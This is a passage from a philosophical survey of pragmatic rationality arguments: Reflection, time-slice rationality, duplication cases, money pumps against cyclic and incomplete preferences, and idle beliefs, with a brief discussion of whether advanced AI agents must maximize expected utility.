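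Vineberg describes a different approach, from Pettigrew's 2020 book. Pettigrew thinks van Fraassen's bets don't bear on Reflection, because they take place at two times and Reflection is a principle about a person's credences at one time. A person who violates Reflection can't be following conditionalization, so if she has a rule for updating her beliefs, the sure loss counts against that rule. Vineberg replies that the person is open to the loss whatever her later credences are, and whether or not she has adopted a rule. Nora, for example, loses $1 even if her friend never telephones and she doesn't change her mind. If being open to a sure loss is itself a sign of irrationality, Pettigrew still has to explain why it isn't one here.

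Rescorla denies that there is a sure loss. He thinks there only seems to be one because philosophers have considered too narrow a range of gambling situations. He leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds. Van Fraassen (2023) replies in *Reflection and conditionalization*, where he says that Rescorla uses a weaker notion of sure loss and weaker assumptions about how well people know their own minds.

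### Reflection as an ideal

Simon Huttegger defended Reflection in 2013 while accepting both van Fraassen's argument and the counterexamples. He thinks a person who violates Reflection falls short of an ideal of consistency, but that violating it may be the most reasonable thing to do in bad circumstances. Mitchell Green and Hitchcock had argued in 1994 that the principle correctly describes an idealized person, whom they called Rational Joe. He sometimes misjudges his evidence, but he is as likely to overestimate it as to underestimate it, and he corrects his mistakes when he notices them.

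Briggs answers that angels never need to apologize, but this is no reason for the rest of us to stop apologizing. Similarly, a person who knows that she forgets things shouldn't imitate someone who doesn't. Also, the imperfection seems to be in the memory the woman will have next year. It would be better if she remembered her spaghetti, but given that she won't, nothing is wrong with her present credence of 0.99.

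A weaker principle, which Briggs calls Qualified Reflection, survives. It says that you should obey Reflection if you are certain that you will conditionalize and that everything you learn will be true. Briggs proves that this follows from the axioms of probability and a few idealizing assumptions, so it doesn't depend on a Dutch book argument. In other cases, your credence should be your expected later credence minus the amount by which you expect it to be too high.

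In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician named Persi is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% confident that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he says. Reflection therefore requires your present credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of heads, to be 1. But it should be 0.95, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guesses correctly. You therefore expect your later credence to be 0.05 too high.

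Briggs's principle doesn't excuse every violation. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Bovens thinks she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives. Briggs thinks she should lower her confidence now, as long as she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Briggs seems right, since the record of other small-town discoveries is already evidence about hers.

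### Time-slice rationality

If Nora isn't irrational this morning and won't be irrational this evening, perhaps there is nothing else to judge. Hedden drew this conclusion in 2015. He holds that being rational is a matter of "believing and behaving sensibly, given your perspective on the world", and that your perspective consists of your present mental states. On this view, called time-slice rationality, conditionalization is at most a useful description of how sensible people's beliefs usually change.

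One argument for the view is that people often don't know their earlier credences, and it seems odd that what they should believe would depend on something they can't find out. Another is that even when they do know, it isn't obvious why those credences should have special authority. Suppose you know your own credences from yesterday and those of two other people whom you consider at least as good at judging evidence. It is unclear why you should update your own and ignore theirs. Christensen raised this point in 2000, extending his comparison of one person at two times with two different people.

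In an online essay, DiGiovanni applies the view to action and argues against dynamic consistency, the requirement that a person's later choices carry out the plan that looked best beforehand. He considers Derek Parfit's example of a man stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she can tell that he will pay her when they arrive. In the desert, he wants to be someone who will pay, but once he is safe in the city, paying will gain him nothing.

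DiGiovanni imagines that the man's mother, who values his life as much as he does, meets him and the driver in the city. The driver is harmless, and demands that she burn $5. Nobody would think that she has to. In DiGiovanni's view, the man in the city is no more bound than she is by what would have been good for him in the desert. He should have committed himself in the desert if he could, but merely intending to pay doesn't commit him, just as declaring your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. If a series of choices leads to a sure loss, the loss results from decisions by two agents, neither of whom fully controls it.

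One objection is that everyone acts on intentions they formed earlier, even if only a second earlier. DiGiovanni replies that normally nothing relevant has changed, so the person would make the same decision again. He also accepts that people may benefit from convincing themselves that they must carry out their plans. But the comparison with the mother leaves out promises. If the man promised to pay, many people would say that he has a reason to pay that his mother lacks. DiGiovanni says that in everyday cases, such as keeping a friend's secret, a person's conscience will make him want to keep his word. This explains why he keeps it, but it doesn't give him a reason to if he feels no such desire.

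In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) objects to the whole approach. He thinks the argument about forgotten credences rests on a misunderstanding of conditionalization. The rule describes how one state of mind should develop into the next. It doesn't tell you to look up your old credences and revise them, as if you were choosing what to believe from scratch. A process can go well or badly even if nobody can inspect its starting point.

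He also asks us to imagine a creature made by joining one-second segments of many different rational people in random order. Each segment would be perfectly rational, but we wouldn't think of the whole as a rational agent, or even as an agent. We expect people to finish their sentences and pursue projects, and he doubts that rational requirements that apply only to single moments could explain why.

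In Schwarz's everyday example, you see somebody put two apples into an empty box and take one out. You should think that one apple is left. A defender of time-slice rationality can answer that you should think so because you now remember the two apples, and that if you had forgotten them, you would have no reason to believe it. Schwarz replies that forgetting is irrational in the same sense as not knowing the answer to a solvable mathematical problem. Ordinary people can't help doing both, but ideal thinkers do neither. Someone who thinks that forgetting is merely unfortunate will not accept this, and the example gives her no reason to.

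### The person who builds a duplicate

Schwarz's main argument starts from the norms that time-slice rationality rejects. He uses them to attack the evidentialist view that beliefs should always be proportional to the evidence.

Suppose you build a machine that can perfectly copy a room and everything in it. On Monday, you set it to copy your kitchen with you sitting at the table. By Saturday, the copy of you exists. It has the same experiences as you and seems to remember going to school, although it is only a few hours old. Your evidence on Saturday appears the same whether you are the original or the copy. If it favours neither possibility, an evidentialist should say that you must become 0.5 confident that you are the original. Elga reached a similar conclusion in 2004 about a villain, Dr Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him.

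Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the original. On Monday, you were confident of this and knew that there would be a copy by Saturday, so nothing you have learned since then should change your mind. He also gives a Dutch book argument. On Monday, you pay $0.90 for a deal that pays $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday, if you have followed the evidentialist's advice, the deal seems worth only about $0.50 to you, so you sell it back for $0.60 and lose $0.30.

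This case resembles that of the forgotten spaghetti, because on Monday you can foresee that you will lose confidence in something true. But the woman who ate the spaghetti can't help forgetting, while nothing forces you to doubt that you are the original. Schwarz therefore thinks you are to blame for the loss.

The bookie isn't guaranteed a profit. Selling your ticket back for 60 cents is equivalent to paying 40 cents for a new ticket that pays $1 if you never went to school. If the bookie can't tell you and the copy apart, he has to offer this new ticket to both of you. The copy never went to school, so the bookie loses 60 cents to it and gains only 30 cents from you. Schwarz acknowledges that the bookie might not make a profit, but says this doesn't matter, because a rational person who cares only about her own wealth wouldn't knowingly make avoidable deals that are certain to reduce it.

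The argument is weakest in its claim that you lose money knowingly. According to the evidentialist, on Saturday you don't know that you bought the first deal. If you are the copy, you didn't, and the $0.40 ticket will make you money. So by Saturday you no longer know, as you did on Monday, that the two deals together would cost you 30 cents. A defender of time-slice rationality will say that no one accepts a loss that she can see is certain, and the bets alone can't refute her.

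Schwarz's argument from wishful thinking doesn't depend on bets. Suppose you have found a lump in your neck that could be cancer. You have 100 copies of yourself made, identical to you except that their lumps are all harmless. If your evidence then doesn't favour your being any particular one of the 101 people, you should be at least 99% confident that your lump is harmless. You have made yourself confident of good news without learning anything about your health. Evidentialists want to forbid this kind of self-deception, so the case should trouble them more than the 30 cents.

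They might reply that real memories are evidence and the copies' false memories aren't, so your evidence would show that you are the original. Schwarz answers with a case in which a treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and you give each a credence of 1/3. Someone opens the red chest in front of you on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, that person puts you during the night into the state of mind you would have been in if the chest had been empty.

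If the treasure is in the blue chest, on Wednesday you will have real memories of two empty chests, and you should be almost certain the treasure is there. If it is in the red or the green chest, you will have only one real memory of an empty chest, and your credence in blue should be 1/2. So your credence in blue goes up wherever the treasure is. On Sunday, a bookie can sell you a ticket that pays $1 if the treasure is not in the blue chest for about 67 cents, and on Wednesday buy it back for 50 cents or less.

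This is less damaging than it looks, because the tampering prevents you from responding differently depending on what you saw. Schwarz accepts that nobody could be built to keep the information. He advises staying at 1/3 for each chest whatever you see, since your beliefs on Wednesday can't reflect what you saw.

He therefore adds a case in which nobody loses any information. You and your friend Pedro go to sleep, and someone tosses a coin that has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies, and you and the copies wake up in 100 identical rooms. If it lands tails, the machine splits you into 99 copies, and Pedro gets the remaining room. When you wake up, you can tell that you aren't Pedro. Someone with your memories is in one of the 100 rooms if the coin landed heads, and in 99 of them if it landed tails. Multiplying the chance of each outcome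 by the corresponding proportion of rooms gives 0.0099 in both cases, so the evidence is evenly balanced and an evidentialist should have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

Schwarz thinks you should keep your credence of 0.99, because you knew that you would wake up in one of these rooms and have learned nothing unexpected. But he says only that you "appear" to be open to a Dutch book if you move to 0.5, because it is unclear how to count your winnings if the coin lands tails and 99 people collect them. As with Sleeping Beauty, we would have to settle whose money counts before we could use the bets to work out what to believe.

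## Inconsistent preferences and sequences of choices

Someone whose beliefs are perfectly coherent can still face a guaranteed loss because of what she prefers. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the first published example, which is set in 1955. A candidate, whom we can call Clara, can have one of three university jobs:

- a full professorship that pays $5,000
- an assistant professorship that pays $6,000
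- an associate professorship that pays $5,500

She prefers the assistant job to the full professorship because it pays a lot more. She prefers the associate job to the assistant job because it has more prestige and pays only a little less. She prefers the full professorship to the associate job for the same reason.

Clara has a contract for the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant contract for $20, and she pays. She pays another $20 to swap that for the associate contract, and a third $20 to swap back to the full professorship. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can make the same offers again.

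Philosophers call preferences like Clara's cyclic. Someone can have cyclic preferences without being confused, for example by comparing options on three criteria and preferring whichever option wins on at least two.

### Seeing the trades coming

If Clara didn't know what the dean would offer next, her loss might show only that he knew more than she did. So we should suppose that he announces all the trades in advance, and that trading stops if she refuses one. In 1986 Frederic Schick objected that she would then see what was coming and refuse to be pumped. She can work this out by starting from the last offer:

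1. At the third offer, she would have the associate contract and have paid $40. She would accept, and end up with the full professorship, $60 poorer.
2. So if she accepts the second offer, she will end up with the full professorship, $60 poorer. If she refuses, she keeps the assistant job, $20 poorer. She prefers that, so she would refuse.
3. So if she accepts the first offer, she will get the assistant job for $20. She prefers that to the full professorship, so she accepts.

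Clara trades once and stops. She has paid $20 for a job she prefers to the one she had, so she has not lost by her own standards.

In Rabinowicz's repaired version of the pump, the dean still makes exactly three offers, but if she turns one down, he repeats it at the next stage. Her final position now depends only on how many times she accepts.

| Trades accepted | Final job | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
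| 0 | Full professor | $0 |
| 1 | Assistant professor | $20 |
| 2 | Associate professor | $40 |
| 3 | Full professor | $60 |

Clara prefers each row to the row above it, so she will accept the last offer whatever she has done before. At the second offer, she knows that she will accept the last one, so accepting now means making one more trade overall, and she accepts. At the first offer, she foresees that accepting will lead to three trades and refusing to two. She prefers three, so she accepts and ends up paying $60 for the contract she already had.

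She would avoid the loss if she could choose between making all three trades and making none, but she never faces that choice, because she knows that refusing now won't stop her from accepting later. Rabinowicz proved that the same thing happens with any number of options and rounds, as long as the payments never become large enough to change her preferences.

### Trusting one's later choices

This reasoning works only if Clara expects to choose rationally even after a mistake. To decide whether to accept the first offer, she has to predict what she would do after refusing it. But by her own reasoning refusing would be irrational, and a person who has just done something irrational may do so again. If she expects further mistakes, accepting the first offer may no longer be rational, and the pump can fail.

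Rabinowicz thought that a short series of choices gives the agent too little evidence to shake her confidence in her own rationality, because she could explain one wrong choice as an isolated slip. Dougherty answers in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that some people have little confidence in their rationality to begin with. Two wrong refusals in a row would also look more like a tendency than a coincidence.

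Gustafsson describes a version, published with Rabinowicz in 2020, that avoids the difficulty. The dean first offers to go away for $20 and leave Clara with the full professorship. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate job for free, and if she refuses that, the assistant job for free. If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship for free.

At the last offer, she would take the assistant job. She prefers the associate job to the assistant job, so she would take the associate job at the second offer. Her first choice is therefore between the associate job and the full professorship minus $20. She prefers the full professorship minus $20, so she pays $20 for a job she could have kept for free.

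Clara can reach this conclusion without trusting herself after a mistake. Suppose refusing to pay the $20 were not a mistake. She would then have no reason to doubt her later choices, so she would expect to end up with the associate job. But she would rather pay the $20 than have that job, so refusing would be a mistake after all.

Dougherty's example does not rely on predictions. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns a pint of each. A trader will offer to swap her vanilla for strawberry, for a small fee that she can set, then a pint of strawberry for chocolate, and then a pint of chocolate for vanilla. Each swap improves what she has, whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three. She ends up with one pint of each flavour and less money.

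Dougherty acknowledges that this works only if Jones's preference between two flavours doesn't depend on what else is in her freezer, and if accepting one swap doesn't cause her to accept or refuse another. His pump therefore doesn't apply to Clara, who can have only one job.

### Seeing a Dutch strategy coming

Foresight seems to protect people from Dutch strategies too. In the earlier example, Nora's bets on her brother's visit cost her $1 whatever happens. She buys two tickets in the morning. If her gloomy friend has made her less confident by the evening that her brother will come, she sells, for $10, a third ticket that pays $20 if he does.

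The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that Nora would foresee this. By her morning credences, the ticket she may sell in the evening is worth $15, so selling it for $10 would cost her $5. There is a 0.2 chance that she will sell it, so her expected loss is $1. She can avoid this expected loss by refusing the morning tickets, provided the bookie then goes home.

In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms (1993) replies to this objection that we have no reason to assume the bookie will go home. Suppose the bookie will make the evening offer whether or not she buys the morning tickets, and adds 10 cents to every bet she accepts.

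- If Nora refuses the morning tickets, her expected result is 0.2 × (−$5 + $0.10), a loss of 98 cents.
- If she buys them, she will lose 70 cents if her confidence drops and 80 cents if it doesn't, so her expected loss is 78 cents.

She therefore buys them. The morning tickets work like insurance against her own change of mind, because they replace a gamble she dislikes with a smaller, certain loss. Skyrms concludes that "seeing it coming" doesn't help her. This argument assumes less than the one about Clara, because Nora doesn't need to predict what she will do in the evening. Each morning ticket leaves her 10 cents better off by her own reckoning, whether or not she makes the evening sale.

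### Three ways of choosing over time

Whether a person with inconsistent preferences loses money depends partly on how she approaches a series of choices. Philosophers distinguish three approaches:

- **Myopic choice.** She treats each offer as if it were the only one she would ever receive.
- **Sophisticated choice.** She predicts what she will choose later and takes those predictions into account, as Clara did when she reasoned back from the last offer.
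- **Resolute choice.** She adopts a plan for the whole series and carries it out, even at points where she would have chosen differently without the plan. Edward McClennen defended this approach in 1990.

The table shows how Clara would fare in each of the dean's three schemes.

| How Clara chooses | A refusal ends the trading | Refused offers return | The dean first offers to go away |
|---|---|---|---|
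| Myopically | Full professor, $60 poorer | Full professor, $60 poorer | Assistant professor, nothing paid |
| With foresight | Assistant professor, $20 poorer | Full professor, $60 poorer | Full professor, $20 poorer |
| By a plan | Never pays for the full professorship | Never pays for the full professorship | Never pays for the full professorship |

Foresight isn't always an advantage. In the last scheme, a myopic Clara sees no point in paying to keep what she has and doesn't want the associate job, so she waits until the dean offers her the assistant job for free. Only a plan protects her in all three schemes.

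Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks less attractive once we ask how it works. Suppose Clara plans to keep the full professorship, and the dean makes his last offer, the assistant job for nothing. She prefers that job, so if she refuses it to stick to her plan, she chooses what she likes less, which Gustafsson considers irrational. He allows that the plan might change her preferences so that she no longer prefers the assistant job. But then she would escape the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, and the point of the money pump argument is that she should give them up.

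Perhaps she cares about keeping to her plans, or about not being a money pump. She could then say that she prefers the full professorship to the assistant job when taking the assistant job would mean abandoning a plan. Gustafsson replies that her reasons for making the plan are no longer relevant by then, and that merely having made it gives her no reason to follow it. A defender of time-slice rationality would agree. McClennen himself didn't think a plan binds later selves merely because an earlier self adopted it. On his view, as Rabinowicz reads him, a person should carry out her plan because it is a reasonable compromise between her earlier and later preferences, and all her selves can gain from it.

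McClennen's answer fits retirement saving better than it fits Clara's case. Someone who saves for retirement can see what each of her selves gains from the plan. At the last offer, Clara gains nothing by refusing, since the dean can no longer take money from her. The plan could have helped her only at the first offer, by giving her a reason to expect that she would keep the full professorship.

### Deciding piece by piece

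Rabinowicz concludes from these cases that every successful scheme works on a person who is "disunified", meaning that she makes separate decisions about matters she could have decided together. If Clara made a single decision about the whole series, she would never choose the full professorship minus $60 over the same post for free. The same goes for Nora and her three bets, and for Ruth and her two tickets.

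The exception is a person who misprices a tautology, because a single bet is enough to exploit her. But Rabinowicz points out that she must either not recognize the tautology or not mind losing money.

In his view, pragmatic arguments therefore support only conditional advice. Consistency protects people from the losses caused by deciding one thing at a time, but the arguments can't show that inconsistency is irrational in itself.

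This makes the arguments about choices over time stronger than those about a single moment. Someone looking at three tickets on a counter can easily consider them together, and would need what Rabinowicz calls artificial blinkers not to. But nobody can settle all her future decisions today, and self-control doesn't always last long enough to carry out a plan. Rabinowicz finds it ironic that the classic Dutch book argument is weaker than its successors. He also thinks the protection is not always worth having. Obeying Reflection would protect Nora from the bookie, but she would have to treat her gloomy friend's influence as evidence about her brother.

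### Levi's objection

Levi reached the opposite conclusion, that only the arguments about a single moment have any force. Someone who buys a Dutch book all at once chooses an option that is worse than another available to her, because refusing all the tickets would have left her better off in every possible case. Clara never does this. At the first offer she can accept or refuse, but she can't yet choose what she will do at the second and third, so refusing everything isn't one of her options. Neither of the options she has is certain to be worse than the other.

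On this view, Clara pays a tax for having cyclic preferences. Changing them to avoid the tax would be like the fox in the fable deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Levi thinks that the change may or may not be a good idea, but that minimal rationality doesn't require it.

Gustafsson replies to these objections that the money pump argument is a criticism of Clara's preferences, not of her first choice, which may be perfectly rational given those preferences. The only thing that prevents her from making sure she keeps the full professorship for free is what she will want later. This is a good reply. Levi compares her with the fox, but what stops the fox is the height of the grapes. The reply also helps against Brian Hedden's comparison of a person's successive selves with two rational prisoners who betray each other and both end up worse off. As Gustafsson notes, the prisoners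 want different things, whereas Clara's selves all have the same preferences.

Rabinowicz responds by changing the example so that Clara could decide on the whole series at the start, and that decision would settle her later choices, but she never thinks of making it. "Refuse everything" is then available to her, just as it is to someone buying tickets at a counter, so the two kinds of argument are on the same footing.

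Levi accepted this and drew a harsher conclusion. He argued that if Clara could consider the whole series but doesn't, she is irrational for ignoring some of her options, whether or not her preferences are cyclic. Her mistake is then in how she deliberates, and neither kind of pragmatic argument counts against her preferences.

Rabinowicz thinks this asks too much, because everyone ignores some of their options in almost every decision. He suggests a weaker requirement: if you consider an option, and something else available is certain to be better, you should consider at least one such alternative. Clara meets this requirement. She only ever considers whether to make the next trade, not whether to accept or refuse everything, and refusing everything isn't certain to be better than making the next trade.

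### Choosing from the whole cycle

Levi does think that cyclic preferences are irrational, but his reason doesn't involve trading. If the dean offered Clara all three contracts at once, she would prefer another contract to whichever one she picked. Levy makes a similar case in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. Levy locates the defect in preferences that can't lead to a stable choice, and treats exploitability as a sign of it.

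Rabinowicz questions whether a cycle always has this result. How someone chooses between two options may not determine how she chooses among three. He calls a cycle benign if she can still make a reasonable choice from the whole set, and vicious if she can't. Gustafsson describes a rule that would make Clara's cycle benign. The rule forbids an option only if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. It allows her any of the three jobs, but not the full professorship minus $20, since she prefers the full professorship for free both to that option and to everything she prefers that option to.

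So the argument from a single choice is open to dispute. A cycle doesn't prevent Clara from choosing among three contracts if she has a rule like this one. But the rule doesn't help her with the dean's repeated offers, because each one gives her a choice between two final outcomes.

### Money pumps for the other axioms

Acyclic preferences are only a small part of what economists and philosophers usually demand. Expected utility theory says that a rational person ranks prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities, by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences fit this description exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

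- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the alternative in both cases is Z.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

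Gustafsson defends all four, though he has a true money pump for only the first three. Transitivity is the closest to what we have seen. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in her coffee and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the options in each pair. She can taste the difference between one and three, and she prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity, although they don't form a cycle.

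Small charges turn these preferences into a cycle. Suppose one lump is free, two lumps cost a cent and three lumps cost two cents. She prefers one free lump to two for a cent, and two for a cent to three for two cents, because she can't taste the difference in either case. But she prefers three for two cents to one free lump, as long as the extra sweetness is worth more than two cents to her. A trader can now treat her as the dean treated Clara.

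For independence, consider Leo, who prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. But he prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because he might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. Many people would agree with him. Yet a one-in-three chance of $3 million is the same as a two-in-three chance of tossing a coin for it, so he violates independence.

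Suppose Leo has a ticket that gives him a two-in-three chance of reaching that coin toss. An exploiter tells him that if he reaches it, he may take $1 million instead of tossing the coin. Leo knows he would take the money, which would leave him with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He prefers the original ticket, so he will pay a small sum in advance to stop the exploiter from making the offer. But he could have kept the original ticket for free by refusing the million. A resolute Leo would plan to refuse, but at the toss he would have to give up a guaranteed $1 million for a gamble he likes less.

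This is a strange thing to pay for, but it protects Leo from a choice that, from his present standpoint, he expects to make badly. Someone who thinks Leo's attitude to risk is reasonable may say that paying for this protection is reasonable too. Gustafsson's argument therefore depends on his principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could have kept for free.

Continuity is harder to defend. Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Suppose he has two candy bars and a one-in-a-trillion chance of dying. He will pay a cent to remove the risk, and would pay the same cent if the risk were a trillion times smaller, so an exploiter can collect the cent while giving up almost nothing. Gustafsson calls this almost a money pump, since the person gets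 a little extra safety for his cent and isn't certain to lose.

Gustafsson also has to answer the objection that money pumps prove too much. In an endless series of trades, as in McGee's endless bets on a coin, each trade can look good to you even if your preferences are sensible, but accepting them all costs you money. He replies that if you were going to accept every later trade, you could foresee this at the first one and would refuse it, so rationality can't require you to accept them all. This shows that sensible preferences don't force you to accept every trade, although he only sketches what you should do instead.

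### Preferences with gaps

Gustafsson's whole case depends on completeness, because his arguments for the other three axioms assume it. Completeness is also the axiom that many people would say they violate. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. If she still prefers neither, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

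Ruth Chang described a simple money pump for such a person in 1997. Suppose Ines has the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer the egg. He then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. She doesn't prefer keeping the album, so she may accept, which leaves her with the egg but a dollar poorer. However, her preferences don't require her to accept either trade. She could keep the egg, or keep the album after the first trade, without ever choosing something she likes less.

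Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that is meant to leave her no choice. The trader makes up to four offers, and trading stops if she accepts one of the first three:

1. She can keep the egg for $1.
2. She can keep the egg for $2.
3. She can have the album for free.
4. She can either keep the egg for free or have the album for $1.

If Ines reaches the fourth offer, she might reasonably choose either option. So if she refuses the free album at the third offer, she might end up paying $1 for the album, and she can't get anything she prefers to having it for free. Caution therefore favours accepting the free album. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between the egg for $2 and the free album, and might reasonably take either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up paying $2 for the egg, and she can't get anything she prefers to the egg for $1. Caution therefore favours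 paying the $1, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing the first three offers.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, Ines won't pay $1 for the album after refusing it for free, and she won't pay $2 for the egg after refusing to pay $1. If she refuses the first offer, she will end up with either the free egg or the free album. Neither is worse to her than the egg for $1, so she has no reason to pay.

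The policy never makes her act against her preferences. To do so, it would have to forbid an option because she likes it less than one she has already declined, when the only other option left is one she likes even less. Both remaining options would then be worse than the one she declined. But if she knew what the trader would offer and could predict her own choices, she would have foreseen this and would not have declined that option.

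Clara can escape the dean's repeated offers only by refusing trades she wants to make, but Ines can escape them by choosing carefully when she prefers neither option.

Gustafsson considers a similar policy and objects that it makes the past matter when it shouldn't. By the fourth offer, the free album is gone and Ines has no preference between the egg and the album for $1, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in buying the album. He accepts that her choices are irrational as a series if she pays $1 for an album she could have had for free, and infers that she must have made the mistake earlier, when she refused the free album. He adds that refusing it was a mistake whatever she chooses afterwards, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what actually happens later.

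The last step is hard to accept. If Ines is certain that she will keep to the policy, she knows that refusing the free album will lead to the free egg, and it is difficult to see what is wrong with preferring neither and taking the egg. Gustafsson's principle may show that she isn't required to follow the policy at the fourth offer. But to show that she must pay, he would have to show that she can't reasonably expect herself to follow it.

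Other rules don't work as well. John Wentworth suggested that someone with gaps in her preferences should trade only for something she strictly prefers. This protects Ines from Chang's pump, because she never gives up the egg. But suppose the trader would offer her the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. Under Wentworth's rule, she would refuse the first trade and miss the extra dollar. The post *Why Not Subagents* argues that anyone who avoids such mistakes must be maximizing utility, but Thornley replies that the post considers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* separates the two kinds of mistake. A person is unexploitable if her preferences never force her into a sure loss, and she satisfies what the essay calls opportunism if she also never passes up a sure gain.

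Thornley's proof assumes that Ines's strict preferences are transitive. Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible decision theory for people with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. If he is right, Ines must either reject that principle, which looks harmless, or give up the transitivity that the proof relies on to protect her.

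The same dispute affects predictions about artificial intelligence. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent is open to exploitation unless its choices maximize expected utility, and other writers on AI safety have inferred that sufficiently advanced systems will behave as if they maximize it. Thornley objects that no theorem establishes this, and that a system with incomplete preferences could avoid sure losses by following his policy. Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, accepts the money pumps for the first three axioms but thinks the argument for continuity fails. A system that would pay a fixed amount to avoid any chance of some infinitely bad outcome violates continuity, but nobody has shown that this makes it easy to exploit. Bales suggests that expected utility might still be a useful simplified model of such systems, as long as we remember that continuity is an assumption.

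## Beliefs that guide no action and beliefs held for their benefits

Ruth's credences and Clara's preferences fail the pragmatic test because of the choices they lead to, but some beliefs don't seem to lead to any choices. Suppose Ruth is also 0.51 confident that it rained on the hill behind her house on a particular day ten thousand years ago, and 0.51 confident that it didn't. Nobody will ever find out, and nothing she plans to do depends on it. If beliefs are irrational only because of what people would lose by acting on them, it isn't clear what could be wrong with these two beliefs.

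### The charge of idleness

The American philosopher Charles Peirce held in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878) that the whole function of thought is to produce habits of action. He counted beliefs that would lead to the same actions as the same belief, even if people word them differently. He thought it foolish for Catholics and Protestants to think they disagreed about the wine used in the Mass if they agreed about all its effects on the senses.

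Ramsey had a similar idea of belief, and one of his ways of measuring it doesn't involve a bet. In "Truth and Probability", a traveller at a crossroads has picked the road he thinks is probably right. He sees someone across the fields and could walk over to ask. Let p be his credence that he has picked the right road, r the value to him of reaching the right place, and w the value of reaching the wrong one. If he asks, he is sure of r, minus the cost of the detour. If he doesn't, he expects pr + (1 − p)w. So the greatest cost f that he will accept is (1 − p)(r − w), which gives

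p = 1 − f/(r − w).

If the right place is worth 10 to him, the wrong place is worth nothing, and he will accept a detour with a disutility of up to 2, his credence is 0.8. If he doesn't care where he ends up, r − w is zero and the formula is undefined.

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky sets a slightly different requirement in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), which is that a belief should tell you what to expect to see or hear. He imagines a student who learns that a novelist is "retropositional", that you can tell this from the "alienated resublimation" in his books, and that alienated resublimation is typical of retropositional writing. The student can pass a quiz on this but has no idea what to expect from the books. Yudkowsky advises giving up beliefs like this.

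Someone who calls a belief idle might draw any of three conclusions. The words may be meaningless, which is what Peirce thought of the claim that something with every sensible property of wine is really blood. The person repeating the words may not believe anything, even though the words mean something to other people, and this may be the student's position. Or the belief may be real but beyond rational criticism, because acting on it could never go badly. Ruth's claims about ancient rain are meaningful and she believes them to some degree, so only the third conclusion would excuse her.

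### Beliefs waiting for an occasion

Ramsey answered part of this objection himself. He claimed only that every belief would lead to action in suitable circumstances. A lump of arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it, because it would kill anyone who did. Similarly, an archaeologist might tell Ruth that footprints from that day survive on the hill only if it rained. Her credence that it rained would then affect whether she thought it worth digging there.

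Few beliefs are idle by this standard. Peirce's definition is just as broad, because it identifies a habit by how it might lead us to act in any possible circumstances, however improbable. But he applied the idea inconsistently. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anyone tries to scratch it, and held that it wouldn't be false to call it soft. He thought that what would have happened if someone had tried was a question about how to arrange the facts, not a question of fact. If so, there is also no fact about what Ruth would do if an archaeologist called, and his definition of a habit, which relies on such facts, fails. In 1905 he withdrew the claim about the diamond.

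Yudkowsky's test can give a different answer from Ramsey's, because some beliefs guide action without predicting any experience. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, he considers a photon sent into empty space. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be so far away that it can never affect us again. He rejects the rule that what you can't see doesn't exist, and thinks we should believe that the photon still exists. He then considers a spaceship full of colonists who will pass beyond our reach in the same way. Whether the launch is worth the effort depends on whether we think they will still exist when they arrive. Another online essay, *This Territory Does Not Exist*, defends, with some caveats, the stricter view that beliefs which don't constrain our expectations are meaningless. The colonists are a serious problem for that view, since whether they will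 still exist seems to be a meaningful question for the people deciding whether to launch.

### A person who wants nothing

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Hájek described a Zen monk who sits looking at Mount Everest. He believes that it is Everest and that K2 is somewhere else, but he is indifferent among all things, so his bets would not reveal these beliefs. They argued that if such a monk is conceptually possible, no account that ties credences to preferences by definition can be right.

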